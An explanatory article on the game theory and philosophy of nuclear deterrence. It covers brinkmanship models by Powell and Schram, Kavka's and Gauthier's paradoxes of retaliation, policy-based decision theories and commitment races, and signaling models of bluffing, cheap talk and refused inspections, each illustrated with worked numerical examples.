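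So crises require uncertainty. Suppose South's stake rises to 50 and its maximum risk to 5 percent, and South sees a 60 percent chance that North will quit when the risk reaches 1 percent and a 40 percent chance that North will hold on much longer. South plans to let the risk reach 1 percent and then quit if North hasn't. The plan is worth 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 950 = 40 if North quits and −9.5 if it doesn't. Its expected value is about 20, so South goes ahead, as it would whenever it saw more than a 19 percent chance that North would quit. If North holds on, two rational states have run a 1 percent risk of nuclear war and South has gained nothing.

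Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which everyone pays the second-highest bid, because the crisis ends when the less determined side quits. The states usually run much less risk than they would be willing to. In his illustration, each state sees an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less, and a state with a resolve of 10 percent runs a risk of about 1.5 percent. The theory is therefore compatible with very cautious leaders. The economist Barry Nalebuff had shown in 1986 that making the risk rise faster would not change how much of it the states run, because they would quit sooner.

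Better technology can raise a state's resolve by reducing its cost of war, but the gain can be small if the state has little at stake. Suppose a large state has a stake of 20 and a cost of war of 980, while a small state whose regime is fighting for survival has a stake of 500 and a cost of 500. The maximum risk of war each would run rather than back down is 2 percent for the large state and 50 percent for the small one. If missile defences halve the large state's cost of war, its maximum risk rises to about 4 percent. They would have to remove 98 percent of the cost to bring it level with the small state. Powell similarly expects the United States to be deterred from overthrowing the governments of small nuclear states, and expects missile defences to change this only modestly unless they are very good. He also finds that, unless the defences are extremely effective, they will probably raise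 the risk of nuclear weapons hitting the United States, because American leaders would push harder in a crisis. This happens even if the leaders know exactly how well the defences work. Crisis statistics can help show whether a larger arsenal adds to resolve in practice.

### Military power and nuclear risk

In these models, conventional forces have no effect on who wins. In Powell's later model, from 2015, a challenger that brings more military power to a dispute is more likely to win any fighting but also makes nuclear escalation more likely. The Saltzman Institute's *Robert Powell Delivers Fifth Annual Kenneth N. Waltz Lecture* describes each move in the model as a choice between gaining a stronger position and avoiding full-scale conflict.

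This example illustrates the trade-off but leaves out most of Powell's model. The challenger's stake is 50, its loss from nuclear war is 950, and conventional losses are small enough to ignore.

| Force sent | Chance of winning | Nuclear risk, mild trade-off | Value | Nuclear risk, sharp trade-off | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 1% | 10.3 | 1% | 10.3 |
| Medium | 70% | 2% | 15.3 | 3% | 5.5 |
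| Large | 90% | 4% | 5.2 | 8% | −34.6 |

The challenger sends the medium force when the trade-off is mild and the small one when it is sharp. Powell finds the same pattern in general, with a less stable nuclear balance making very violent conflict less likely but lower-level conflict more likely. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox. He also finds that the challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve.

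This is somewhat reassuring for a weaker state, since its opponent may not dare to use its full conventional strength. But the opponent may look for ways to escape the trade-off. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that threats of limited conventional success can coerce a nuclear-armed state. One condition is that the challenger has an option that would work without crossing the thresholds it wants to stay below. Precise weapons and good intelligence probably make such options easier to find.

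Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, questions Powell's assumption that more force always means more nuclear risk. In Schram's model, the risk depends on how long the war lasts, because a longer war gives more opportunities for accidents, overzealous commanders and attacks on command systems. Evenly matched armies fight longest, so sending overwhelming force can be the safer choice. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so quickly, when Powell's model would predict restraint.

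The model has three steps. The defender first chooses how strong to make its conventional forces. The challenger decides whether to challenge, and the defender then fights or gives in. To deter, the defender's chance of winning has to be high enough to meet two conditions: the defender must be willing to fight, and the challenger must expect to lose by fighting. If war is to last three months on average when the armies are evenly matched, the conditions simplify to

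- defender willing to fight: chance of winning of at least 1 − (defender's stake / defender's yearly cost of fighting);
- challenger unwilling to fight: defender's chance of winning of at least challenger's stake / challenger's yearly cost of fighting.

Each side's expected yearly loss includes the risk of nuclear war. If conventional fighting causes a loss of 60 a year, a nuclear war would cause a loss of 1,000, and the yearly risk of nuclear war is 2 percent, the expected loss is 60 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 80 a year.

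| Stake for each side | Chance of winning needed, no nuclear risk | With nuclear risk | Condition that sets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 62.5% | Challenger unwilling to fight |
| 20 | 67% | 75% | Defender willing to fight |

Nuclear risk therefore helps the defender when both sides care a lot about the dispute, because it deters a challenger who would otherwise have fought. When neither side cares much, it hurts the defender, because it makes the defender less willing to fight and the challenger knows this. Schram gives West Germany as a probable example of the first situation and many Cold War disputes outside Europe as examples of the second. When only one side cares a lot, it is harder to tell whether nuclear risk helps or hurts the defender.

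In this model, delegating or automating launch decisions raises the nuclear risk, so a commitment device that strengthens the defence of a vital interest could weaken that of a minor one. The model covers only disputes over which neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war, and only the defender can build up its forces. Schram acknowledges that letting the challenger arm too would sometimes undermine the results.

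### Chance and choice

Pauly and McDermott dispute the idea that brinkmanship works because a nuclear war can start without anyone choosing it. They argue that after an aircraft collision, a false radar alarm or even an accidental detonation, a leader always has to decide how to respond, and a rational one would not choose suicide. If they are right, chance just moves the credibility problem to a later stage of the crisis. Powell had seen part of the difficulty in 1985, when he wrote that the threat "relies on a particular irrational act".

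Their own explanation is that the uncertainty comes from the leaders. Angry people take more risks and are more confident of winning, while frightened people are more careful, and no one can be sure which state the other leader will be in. The desire for revenge matters too. In 1991, Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that if it used chemical or biological weapons, the American people would "demand vengeance". On this view, the threat to retaliate for an attack on the homeland is believable largely because people know what anger is like. *Putin and the Psychology of Nuclear Brinksmanship*, by McDermott, Pauly and Slovic, applies the argument to the war in Ukraine. It concludes that nobody can assess the odds of Russian nuclear use precisely, but that they are high enough for Western governments to plan for it.

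The best reply is that Schelling's theory needs both sides to believe that continuing the crisis carries some risk of nuclear war, but that risk doesn't have to come from a chance event that bypasses leaders. The formula for maximum risk is the same whether the cause is a faulty radar or a furious president, and Schelling included panic and imperfect decision-making among the sources of risk. This seems to rescue the basic idea that a suicidal threat can be believed.

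The formula for maximum risk can include emotion, but then nobody can work out in advance which side has the lower maximum and is predicted to give way. Powell keeps the payoffs constant during a crisis because the game is much harder to analyse otherwise. In the earlier example, South has a stake of 10 and a maximum risk of 1 percent. If an insult from North makes backing down worse by 90, South's stake becomes 100 and its cost of war, measured from backing down, becomes 900, so its maximum risk rises to 10 percent. North, which expected to prevail with its maximum of 5 percent, now has the lower maximum and may not know it.

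Leaders may also misjudge the risk. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, discusses overconfidence and other common biases, and expects them to do most harm in personalist regimes, where advisers are chosen for loyalty and rarely contradict the leader. Such a leader might be too optimistic about new technology, or might not believe that the other side could retaliate. This is a particular worry when one side has a technological lead. In the earlier example, an actual 5 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter a calm attacker, but not one whose staff have told him that the chance is 0.5 percent.

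Some scholars doubt that threats that leave something to chance have much effect. In a roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's article (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues 2023), Joshua Rovner suggested that such threats may neither give leverage nor cause escalation. Pauly and McDermott replied that the net effect is still unclear. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser have called brinkmanship a myth, because leaders in crises try to keep control. Powell, however, cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's finding that American officials in the Cuban missile crisis believed war could come without a deliberate decision, accepted some risk of it, and used that risk to influence the Soviet Union.

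Game models can't settle this dispute. They can show that a threat may work even if no one is certain to carry it out, and that rational states may end up in a nuclear war that neither wants. They can also show why researchers disagree, as with Powell and Schram, who differ over whether a larger force makes escalation more likely. But no one can measure resolve before a crisis, and afterwards one can always say that whoever backed down must have had less of it. Schram's reading of Hungary also explains the event after the fact, and the Soviet Union had other reasons to act quickly.

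*Coercive Diplomacy* (2002), a paper on Ellsberg's website that re-examines such models in light of the Vietnam War, calls their relevance to other real crises "both limited and suspect". It finds that officials understood some of the complications the theorists had ignored. But the officials seem to have made other simplifications found in the models, which helps explain why they adopted a coercive policy that should have looked unpromising.

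## Philosophical arguments over whether retaliation can be rational

Game theorists have mostly modeled whether an attacker will believe a threat, while philosophers have spent more effort on what a leader should do if the attack comes anyway. By then the threat has failed to deter, and retaliating won't bring back the people killed.

Suppose a country faces a 10 percent chance of a nuclear attack that would kill 100 million of its people. If its leader sincerely intends to retaliate, the chance falls to 1 percent. Retaliation would kill another 50 million people, nearly all of them civilians who had no part in the attack, and would save nobody. The leader wants as few people as possible to die, wherever they live.

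| | No threat | Sincere threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack | 10% | 1% |
| Deaths if the attack comes | 100 million | 150 million |
| Expected deaths | 10 million | 1.5 million |

Before any attack, the intention to retaliate saves 8.5 million lives on average. Once the missiles have landed, the leader has to choose between 100 million deaths without retaliation and 150 million with it. Retaliating is no worse than it would have been the day before. But the leader now knows that the attack, which had a 1 percent chance of happening, has happened, so the lower chance of attack is no longer a reason to retaliate.

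The policy is worth adopting as long as retaliation would kill fewer than (10 − 1)/1 = 9 times as many people as the attack, which here means 900 million. But even when the policy is worth adopting, carrying out the retaliation is a mistake by this leader's standards if it kills anyone at all.

A bluff that deterred attack equally well would be better still, because the expected toll would be 1 million. Sincerely intending to retaliate is worthwhile only if a bluff would leave the chance of attack above 1.5 percent.

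### Kavka's paradoxes

*Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) describes Special Deterrent Situations, in which a defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent a terrible and unjust attack. The intention would very likely prevent the attack. Retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less, and there would be conclusive moral reasons against it. Bluffing must also be unlikely to work, perhaps because secrets leak. Kavka expected few real situations to meet that condition, but noted that writers on strategy often said nuclear deterrence required a real intention to retaliate.

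Kavka then assumed that when enormous harm is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected result, provided that people would otherwise suffer serious injustice and that the risk of doing something inherently evil is small. It follows that the leader should form the intention to retaliate, even though it would be wrong to retaliate. This contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong, which Kavka said philosophers never question. Someone who plans a murder, and fails only because the victim dies of a heart attack first, seems as bad as a murderer. Kavka replied that intentions usually matter because of the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, the intended act never happens.

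Another paradox is that a leader who is both rational and good cannot form the intention to retaliate, because they can see that the reasons against it are conclusive. A further paradox is that they might therefore have a duty to corrupt themselves, for instance through a re-education programme that made them value revenge above the lives of innocent people. Kavka compared this with handing the decision to a vengeful subordinate or a machine, except that the leader's own later self would make it. By the same argument, a leader who is already vengeful might be wrong to reform.

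Kavka acknowledged that someone can reject all of this if they believe it is always wrong to make oneself less virtuous or to risk deliberately committing a massacre. In the example, though, that person has to accept 8.5 million more expected deaths.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) showed that the difficulty doesn't depend on morality. In its thought experiment, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, you will be paid hours before it is time to drink. You are free to change your mind, but you may not hire a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or a hypnotist to implant the intention.

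Planning to form the intention, take the money and leave the toxin doesn't work, because someone who plans to leave the toxin doesn't intend to drink it. You know that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. Kavka concluded that we can't intend whatever we like, because reasons for acting limit our intentions just as evidence limits our beliefs.

The leader similarly has an excellent reason to intend to retaliate but no reason to do it. If Kavka is right, a clear-headed leader who cares only about saving lives can't sincerely threaten retaliation, and an enemy who understands this won't believe the threat. The desire for revenge that Pauly and McDermott emphasise could give real leaders a reason to retaliate.

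### Gauthier's case for carrying out the threat

The philosopher David Gauthier came to the opposite conclusion in a 1984 article. He agreed with Kavka that a rational person can't intend to do something irrational. Kavka had inferred that a rational leader can't intend to retaliate, because retaliating would be irrational. Gauthier argued that intending to retaliate is rational because it serves the leader's aims best, so retaliating must be rational too.

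MacIntosh (1991) points out in *Retaliation Rationalized* that calling retaliation rational because the threat of it is useful sounds like arguing that something must be true because it would be useful if it were. Gauthier's fuller argument is that people who judge every act separately can't deter anyone when carrying out the threat would bring them no benefit, but people who first adopt the most useful disposition and then act on it can. These people do better by their own standards, and on this view their acts are rational because the disposition is.

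Mark Vorobej objected to Gauthier that the most useful disposition before an attack is to retaliate, but after the attack it is to hold back. Someone who chooses the most useful disposition will therefore switch, and since they can foresee this, they can't sincerely intend to retaliate. Gauthier could answer that it is more useful to be someone who never switches, but MacIntosh replies that this also stops being useful after the attack.

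Brams and Kilgour similarly object that Gauthier's calculations make sense only if some earlier commitment guarantees retaliation. But with a commitment device, nobody has to choose to retaliate. MacIntosh's own solution is that the leader's preferences should change. If wanting to minimise deaths leads to more deaths than wanting revenge, the leader has a reason to start wanting revenge, and will then have an ordinary reason to retaliate. This looks a lot like Kavka's self-corruption, described more favourably.

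Gauthier later changed his mind in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which compared threats with assurances. A farmer whose crops ripen first wants his neighbour's help, and offers to help in return. He is about to retire to Florida, so he will have nothing to gain from keeping his word. But if he keeps it, he will still be better off than if he had harvested alone, and Gauthier thought this made it rational to keep it. Gauthier would drink the toxin for the same reason, since a day's illness and a million dollars are better than neither. But a leader who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if he had never made it. Even if the attack would have come anyway, retaliating leads to 150 million deaths, compared with 100 million if he had made no threat.

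A general policy of making threats can still justify carrying out a threat that failed to deter. Suppose a firm punishes rivals that cut prices. It gains 5 whenever a rival holds back and loses 8 whenever it has to punish one. If nine rivals hold back and one doesn't, the firm is 37 ahead even after punishing the tenth. But no earlier success could make up for a nuclear war. Gauthier concluded that a rational agent cannot sincerely make an "apocalyptic threat", one that would bring utter disaster on the agent if it failed. According to Finkelstein's *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (1999), he later stopped appealing to policies altogether, because the first threat might fail before the policy had produced any benefit.

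Finkelstein thinks the important difference is between plans with a certain payoff and plans with a risky one, whether they involve assurances or threats. One of Gauthier's examples supports this. A farmer gets 5 by working alone. Exchanging help would give him an 80 percent chance of 8 and a 20 percent chance of 0, or 6.4 on average. The neighbour will help only if the farmer promises to help in return whatever happens. If the farmer is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves him with 0 instead of 5, so Gauthier's 1994 test would allow him to break it. The neighbour can foresee this and won't help, so the farmer misses a worthwhile exchange. Anyone who thinks a rational farmer should be able to make that promise has some reason to think a rational leader could threaten nuclear retaliation.

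### Lewis on judging the policy and the act separately

Gauthier had argued that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, saw no inconsistency. He held that forming the intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are different acts, and he agreed with Kavka that the first can be right and the second wrong. The sad thing, he wrote, is that the right one might cause the wrong one. He also thought that nobody needed a single verdict on the soldiers who would do the firing, since they protect their country and also stand ready to commit a massacre.

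This seems right as a matter of logic, but it doesn't explain how the leader could acquire an intention that they can see they shouldn't carry out. Lewis suggested that one might implant a desire that didn't fit with one's other desires, which is again close to self-corruption.

Lewis also thought that the paradox had nothing to do with actual American deterrence. After an attack, a president would not know how much of the country or of the enemy's arsenal was left. A counterattack might be useless, or it might destroy missiles that the enemy was about to fire. In the example, a counterattack with a better than even chance of preventing a second attack on the same scale can be expected to save more lives than it takes, so the conflict between policy and act disappears. A president could therefore intend to strike back only if it seemed right at the time. Lewis thought this would deter well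 enough, since even a counterattack aimed only at missiles would do dreadful damage.

But he was writing about a very large arsenal. A defender with a handful of missiles has little hope of destroying the attacker's reserve after a disarming strike that spares the defender's cities, so a counterattack is much less likely to save lives.

In this situation the policy itself may not be worth adopting. In the earlier example, the defender lost 10 from such a strike, or 100 if it retaliated and lost its cities too. Without a threat, a 10 percent chance of attack gives an expected loss of 1. A sincere threat lowers the chance to 1 percent but raises the loss to 100, so the expected loss is still 1. If a cleaner strike caused a loss of only 5, the expected loss without a threat would be 0.5, and the threat would leave the defender worse off even in advance, unless the defender expected to lose something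 else afterwards, such as its independence. A technological lead can therefore weaken the case for intending to retaliate as well as for retaliating.

### Decision theories that choose policies

In causal decision theory, which many philosophers and economists take as standard, an agent picks the act with the best consequences from now on. In updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent instead picks a policy, meaning a plan for every situation it might meet. It picks the policy that would have looked best before it learned which situation it is in, and then sticks to it. In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, the agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that other people may have predicted, and picks the output with the best overall results, including its effect on those predictions.

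An updateless leader in the example compares 1.5 million deaths with 10 million and retaliates after the attack, because news of the attack doesn't change that comparison. Functional decision theory recommends the same thing in versions where the agent also settles its whole policy in advance. This is close to Gauthier's 1984 position, but Vorobej's objection doesn't apply here because the agent never chooses again. Someone who agrees with Lewis can still reply that this only describes the kind of agent it was useful to be, and that the retaliation kills 50 million people for nothing.

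Such an agent would also look for the least destructive policy that deters. If a 30 percent chance of retaliation were enough to keep the chance of attack at 1 percent, expected deaths would fall from 1.5 million to 1.15 million.

This reasoning depends on the enemy being able to predict the policy. If the enemy can't, the chance of attack stays at 10 percent, and intending to retaliate raises expected deaths from 10 million to 15 million. British prime ministers set their retaliation policy in sealed letters to submarine commanders, which no enemy can read.

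The same reasoning can favour refusing to give in to threats. Suppose a state loses 50 if it gives in to a demand and 1,000 if it is punished for refusing. If a state known to give in faces demands half the time, it loses 25 on average. If a state known to refuse faces demands 1 percent of the time, it loses 10 on average, even if punishment always follows. Refusing is the better policy as long as the state that refuses faces demands less than 2.5 percent of the time. Gauthier also suggested that a policy of resisting threats may be the rational response to someone who makes them.

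Whether refusing to give in deters future threats depends partly on who is watching. In an example from the forum post *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, a blackmailer with twenty victims gains by punishing one who refuses, because the other nineteen will then pay. A government that faces many terrorist groups has an incentive to refuse their demands, since giving in to one group encourages the rest. The United States and the Soviet Union had no audience of comparable powers, and the post does not identify a "best behaviour" for that case.

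### Commitments against each other

An attacker can also choose a policy. If the defender decides always to retaliate and the attacker decides to ignore all threats of retaliation, neither will back down. Some writers use the term "commitment race" for the rush to commit before the other side does.

Suppose two leaders are in a dispute. For each, giving way is worth 0, winning is worth 50 and nuclear war is worth −950. Two flexible leaders would split the stake for 25 each. A leader who has committed never to give way wins against a flexible one, but two committed leaders go to war. Committing is better if the chance that the other leader has also committed is below about 2.6 percent. If each leader puts that chance at 2 percent, committing has an expected value of 30 and staying flexible 24.5, so both commit and war is certain.

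Functional decision theory offers a partial solution. Two leaders who know they reason in exactly the same way know they will make the same choice. They only have to compare the payoff if both commit (−950) with the payoff if both stay flexible (25), so they stay flexible. But leaders of rival states can't be sure they are that alike. They could instead commit only after checking that the other side hasn't, but an opponent who expects this has a strong reason to commit first.

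## Game models of bluffing about hidden forces

A defender usually knows more than its attacker about whether its missiles would survive a strike. It knows how many it has, where they are and whether they work, while the attacker must rely on satellites, spies and guesses. Game theorists call this private information, meaning something one side knows about its own forces or resolve that the other doesn't. It lets a state with a vulnerable force appear to have a secure one, and makes it harder for a state with a secure force to prove that it isn't bluffing.

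### How much doubt is enough

Suppose there are two kinds of defender. A strong one has a force that would survive a disarming strike and retaliate. A weak one has a force that the strike would destroy, or no force at all. The defender knows which kind it is, but the attacker knows only that there is a chance p that it is strong. Attacking a weak defender brings the gain W and attacking a strong one the loss D, so p plays the part that s played in Ellsberg's decision model. An attacker with no fear of being struck first holds off if

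p > W / (W + D).

When W is 10 and D is 1,000, a chance of retaliation above about 1 percent is enough to deter an attack, so an attacker who is 98 percent sure of destroying every missile should still hold off. At stakes like these, even a small doubt deters, and a weak defender may only need to keep quiet about its forces.

Doubt is less likely to deter a frightened attacker, who in the earlier example needed a 21 percent chance of retaliation to be deterred. It is also less likely to deter if retaliation would be mild compared with the prize, perhaps because the attacker has good missile defences or expects only a few warheads to get through. If W is 40 and D is 60, the chance of retaliation needed to deter is 40 percent.

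### When attackers call the bluff

If W is still 40, D is still 60, and 20 percent of defenders are strong, an attacker that learns nothing more expects 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 = 20 from an attack, so it attacks every defender. Strong defenders would like to show their strength, for instance by parading their missiles, and weak ones would like to imitate them. Suppose that a convincing bluff, with dummy missiles and fake bases, lowers a weak defender's payoff by 30, and that an attack lowers it by 100. A strong defender can make the same show while losing almost nothing, because it has real missiles and bases.

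In equilibrium, weak defenders bluff only some of the time. If none bluffed, the attacker would believe every claim of strength, and a weak defender could avoid a loss of 100 by giving up 30 to bluff. If all bluffed, the attacker would ignore the claims and attack everyone, and each bluffer would lose another 30 for nothing.

- **How often weak defenders bluff.** They bluff just often enough to leave the attacker undecided when it meets a claim of strength. For that, 40 percent of the claimants must be strong. Out of 100 defenders, the 20 strong ones all claim strength, so there must be 20/0.4 = 50 claimants, of whom 30 are bluffing. That is 37.5 percent of the 80 weak defenders.
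- **How often the attacker attacks claimants.** It does so just often enough to leave weak defenders undecided about bluffing. A weak defender who admits weakness loses 100 for certain. One who bluffs loses 30, plus 100 if the attacker attacks anyway. The two are equal when the chance of attack is 70 percent.

| Defenders | Out of 100 | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, claim strength | 20 | 14 |
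| Weak, bluff | 30 | 21 |
| Weak, admit it | 50 | 50 |

Bluffing can look random even if no defender chooses at random. If some weak defenders lose less by bluffing than others, those who lose least will bluff, and an attacker who can't observe these differences will see what looks like a random mixture.

The attacker gains nothing from the claims. It breaks even on claimants and gains 40 from each of the other 50 defenders, an average of 20 per defender, which is what it would get by attacking everyone. The strong defenders gain because the attacker now attacks only 70 percent of them. But 14 attacks still end in retaliation, which both sides would have avoided if the attacker had known which defenders were strong.

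Raising the loss from bluffing reduces attacks on states that claim to have hidden forces. It doesn't reduce the number of bluffers until that loss equals the loss from being attacked. Suppose a state loses 100 if it is attacked. If it loses 60 by bluffing, the attacker attacks only 40 percent of claimants. If it loses nothing by bluffing, the attacker attacks all of them and the claims are worthless. So a strong state gains from a display that is hard to fake, even if just as many weak states fake it.

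If a technological lead in sensors and warheads lets the attacker cut the share of strong defenders from 20 to 10 percent, only 15 of the 90 weak defenders can bluff, and the attacker attacks about 93 defenders out of 100 instead of 85. But when D is 1,000 and W is 10, about half of the weak defenders can bluff before an attack becomes worthwhile, even if only one defender in 200 is strong.

States can bluff about their resolve in much the same way. In an example from Slantchev's *Military Threats*, a state's stake in a dispute is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The state threatens to fight if its stake is above one-half, but would fight only if it is above three-quarters. Before any threat, its opponent sees a 25 percent chance that it would fight, and after a threat, a 50 percent chance. An opponent that believed every threat would encourage constant bluffing, so it must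 sometimes resist. In Slantchev's model, as in Powell's, the danger comes from uncertainty. Two states can get into a crisis even when neither would fight.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal, meaning an act that a bluffer would be unwilling to imitate. A state can sink costs by spending money up front that it can't recover whatever happens, for example to mobilize troops. Or it can tie its hands by setting up a penalty that it will suffer only if it backs down, like the forfeits on Ellsberg's list. For example, a leader might make a public vow that voters would punish them for breaking.

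This example uses the structure of Fearon's model with made-up numbers. A defender's stake is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the defender knows its value. In a war, the defender would have an even chance of keeping the stake and would lose 30 from the fighting, so war is worth half the stake minus 30. Giving in is worth 0, so the defender would fight if its stake were above 60. If the challenger is sure the defender will fight, there is an even chance that the challenger backs down.

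The defender must spend 30 to prove its resolve by sinking costs. A defender with a stake of 60 just breaks even, because it has an even chance of keeping the 60 peacefully and war is worth nothing to it. A defender with a stake of 50 doesn't bluff, because it would spend 30 for an expected gain of 25. The defender can instead tie its hands with a vow that would cost it 100 to break, so any defender that makes the vow will fight if resisted. The vow is worth 0.5 × stake + 0.5 × (0.5 × stake − 30), which is positive for any stake above 20.

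| | Sinking costs | Tying hands |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders who signal | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of war | 20% | 40% |
| Defender's average gain | 6 | 24 |

Fearon found the same pattern more generally. Leaders don't bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands (vowing to act, which hurts them only if they back down) or by sinking costs (spending money up front). They do better on average by tying their hands, but at a greater risk of war, because leaders with smaller stakes also make vows and are then stuck with them. Sinking costs discourages leaders with smaller stakes from signaling.

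In Fearon's model, a very determined defender spends no more than a moderately determined one. The challenger only needs to know whether the defender would fight, so any spending beyond what proves this is wasted.

Pure examples of sunk-cost or tied-hands signals are hard to find. Slantchev suggests that American nuclear missiles in Western Europe may have been a sunk cost, since they were expensive but would not have changed the result of an all-out war. He is more doubtful about tied hands, because a leader has to be able to arrange a punishment for backing down that is worse than war, and it's unclear why citizens would punish a leader for keeping them out of a war. Kennedy made public threats during the Cuban missile crisis, yet the historian John Lewis Gaddis concluded that he would probably have backed down if necessary, whatever the political damage.

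### What mere words can convey

A statement is cheap talk if making it does not itself reduce the speaker's payoff. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer. Much of the later work on diplomacy draws on this result, according to Trager (2024) in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*. Rival states want different things but usually share a wish to avoid war, so cheap talk between them can convey some information.

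Reputation might also discourage bluffing. Trager cites Anne Sartori's argument that states keep their threats honest because they want others to believe them later. This seems weak protection against bluffs about a second-strike force. Only an attack would expose the bluff, and a state under attack would have much worse problems than a damaged reputation.

*Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) models bluffing in cyber deterrence. A defender can't easily prove its strength because showing a cyber weapon lets the enemy fix the flaw it depends on. In the model, the defender's ability to retaliate is either high or low, and it can claim either with no direct penalty for lying. The attacker hears the claim and decides whether to attack. The defender then decides whether to retaliate based on an unreliable alarm.

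This game has no equilibrium in which all defenders are honest, because either strong or weak defenders would always gain by pretending to be the other kind. It always has an equilibrium in which claims mean nothing, and sometimes also one in which they carry some information. In one of the researchers' examples, 40 percent of defenders are strong, and the alarm sounds in 80 percent of attacks and 45 percent of the time when there is no attack. In the informative equilibrium, strong defenders always claim to be strong, and weak ones do so about 44 percent of the time. The attacker then attacks 71.5 percent of the time overall, compared with 77.2 percent in the equilibrium where claims mean nothing.

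The paper's formulas imply that claiming strength deters attack less well than admitting weakness. The attacker attacks about 87 percent of the defenders who claim strength and only 41 percent of those who admit weakness. Defenders who claim strength retaliate whether or not the alarm sounds, so the attacker gains little by not attacking. Those who admit weakness retaliate only after an alarm, and not always then. This makes peace more attractive to the attacker, which is why a weak defender may be willing to tell the truth.

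In another example, informative talk raises the rate of attack from 26 to 73 percent but leaves the defender slightly better off, because the defender makes fewer mistaken retaliations and more of the attacks come when it is strong and can hit back well. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence". It could make sense for a computer network that suffers constant minor attacks, but not for a nuclear force, where one mistaken retaliation or one undeterred attack would be a catastrophe. The model shows that mere words can carry information between enemies, but it gives little reason to think they would stop a disarming strike.

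### Refusing inspections

In the models so far, the defender's forces are fixed. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, study what happens when the defender also decides whether to arm. A big power faces a small power that starts without advanced weapons and can invest in a programme to acquire them. The programme may fail, and only the small power learns the result. It can then admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, or refuse them. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

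The big power's leader may be a dove, who wouldn't attack even an unarmed state, a hawk, who would attack even an armed one, or an opportunist, who would attack only if the small power were unarmed. The small power's leader has a small chance of being "crazy", for instance likely to share the weapons with terrorists.

Suppose, again for illustration, that 40 percent of the big power's possible leaders are doves, 50 percent opportunists and 10 percent hawks. An attack lowers the small power's payoff by 100 if it is unarmed and by 10 if it is armed. The programme lowers its payoff by 18 and succeeds half the time.

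If inspectors always reveal the truth, an unarmed small power has a 60 percent chance of being attacked and an expected loss of 60. An armed one deters the opportunists, so its expected loss is 1. Trying to arm gives a small power an even chance of cutting its expected loss from 60 to 1. That chance is worth 29.5, more than the 18 it takes to try, so every small power tries to arm.

If the small power refuses inspections, its hidden weapons don't deter any additional attackers and only reduce the loss from an attack by 90. When the chance of attack is 40 percent, the programme is worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 90 = 18, exactly its cost. Some small powers will arm and others won't, and the opportunists can't tell which. If fewer armed, more opportunists would attack, and arming would be worth more than it costs.

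How many small powers arm depends on the big power's payoffs. Suppose that a tenth of small powers are crazy and always try to arm, and that attacking costs the big power 10 more if the state is armed. Leaving an armed state alone costs it 30 if that state is crazy and 2 if it isn't. If the least eager opportunist that attacks would gain 1 from attacking an unarmed state, then in equilibrium 5 percent of small powers are armed and crazy and 25 percent are armed and normal. Attacking is then worth 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2, and waiting is worth −(0.05 × 30 + 0.25 × 2) = −2.

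| | Inspections | No inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Small power is armed | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of attack if armed | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of attack if unarmed | 60% | 40% |
| Normal small power's expected loss, with programme costs | 48.5 | 40 |

Baliga and Sjöström use the phrase "deterrence by doubt" for policies like Iraq's before 2003, where a small power refuses inspections and leaves a big power unsure whether it is armed. In the model, 70 percent of small powers are unarmed, but a fifth of the big power's possible leaders are opportunists who hold off because of this doubt. Refusing inspections reduces arming, but it also causes mistakes, because the other opportunists attack without knowing whether the small power is armed. In 30 percent of cases, it has weapons that would have deterred them.

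In this equilibrium, normal small powers with weapons hide them rather than invite inspectors in, even though known weapons deter opportunists. A crazy leader gains more than a normal one from having weapons in peacetime, so the big power would take a sudden disclosure as a sign of craziness, and then even a dove might attack.

Hawks and doves do at least as well under ambiguity as under inspections. They would act the same way whatever the inspectors found, so they care only about how many small powers arm, and fewer arm under ambiguity. Opportunists want the information, so they may prefer inspections. The usual case for inspections is right when weapons are expensive enough. If the programme cost 30, a small power wouldn't find it worth starting even under inspection, so the big power would gain nothing from ambiguity.

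Cheap talk can also help in this model, but here the attacker sends the messages. Opportunists send a tough message that amounts to a demand for inspections, and the small power then tries to arm and discloses its weapons if it succeeds. Hawks and doves both send a conciliatory message, which makes the small power less likely to arm. This stops working if there are too many hawks, because the small power then suspects that a conciliatory message comes from a hawk.

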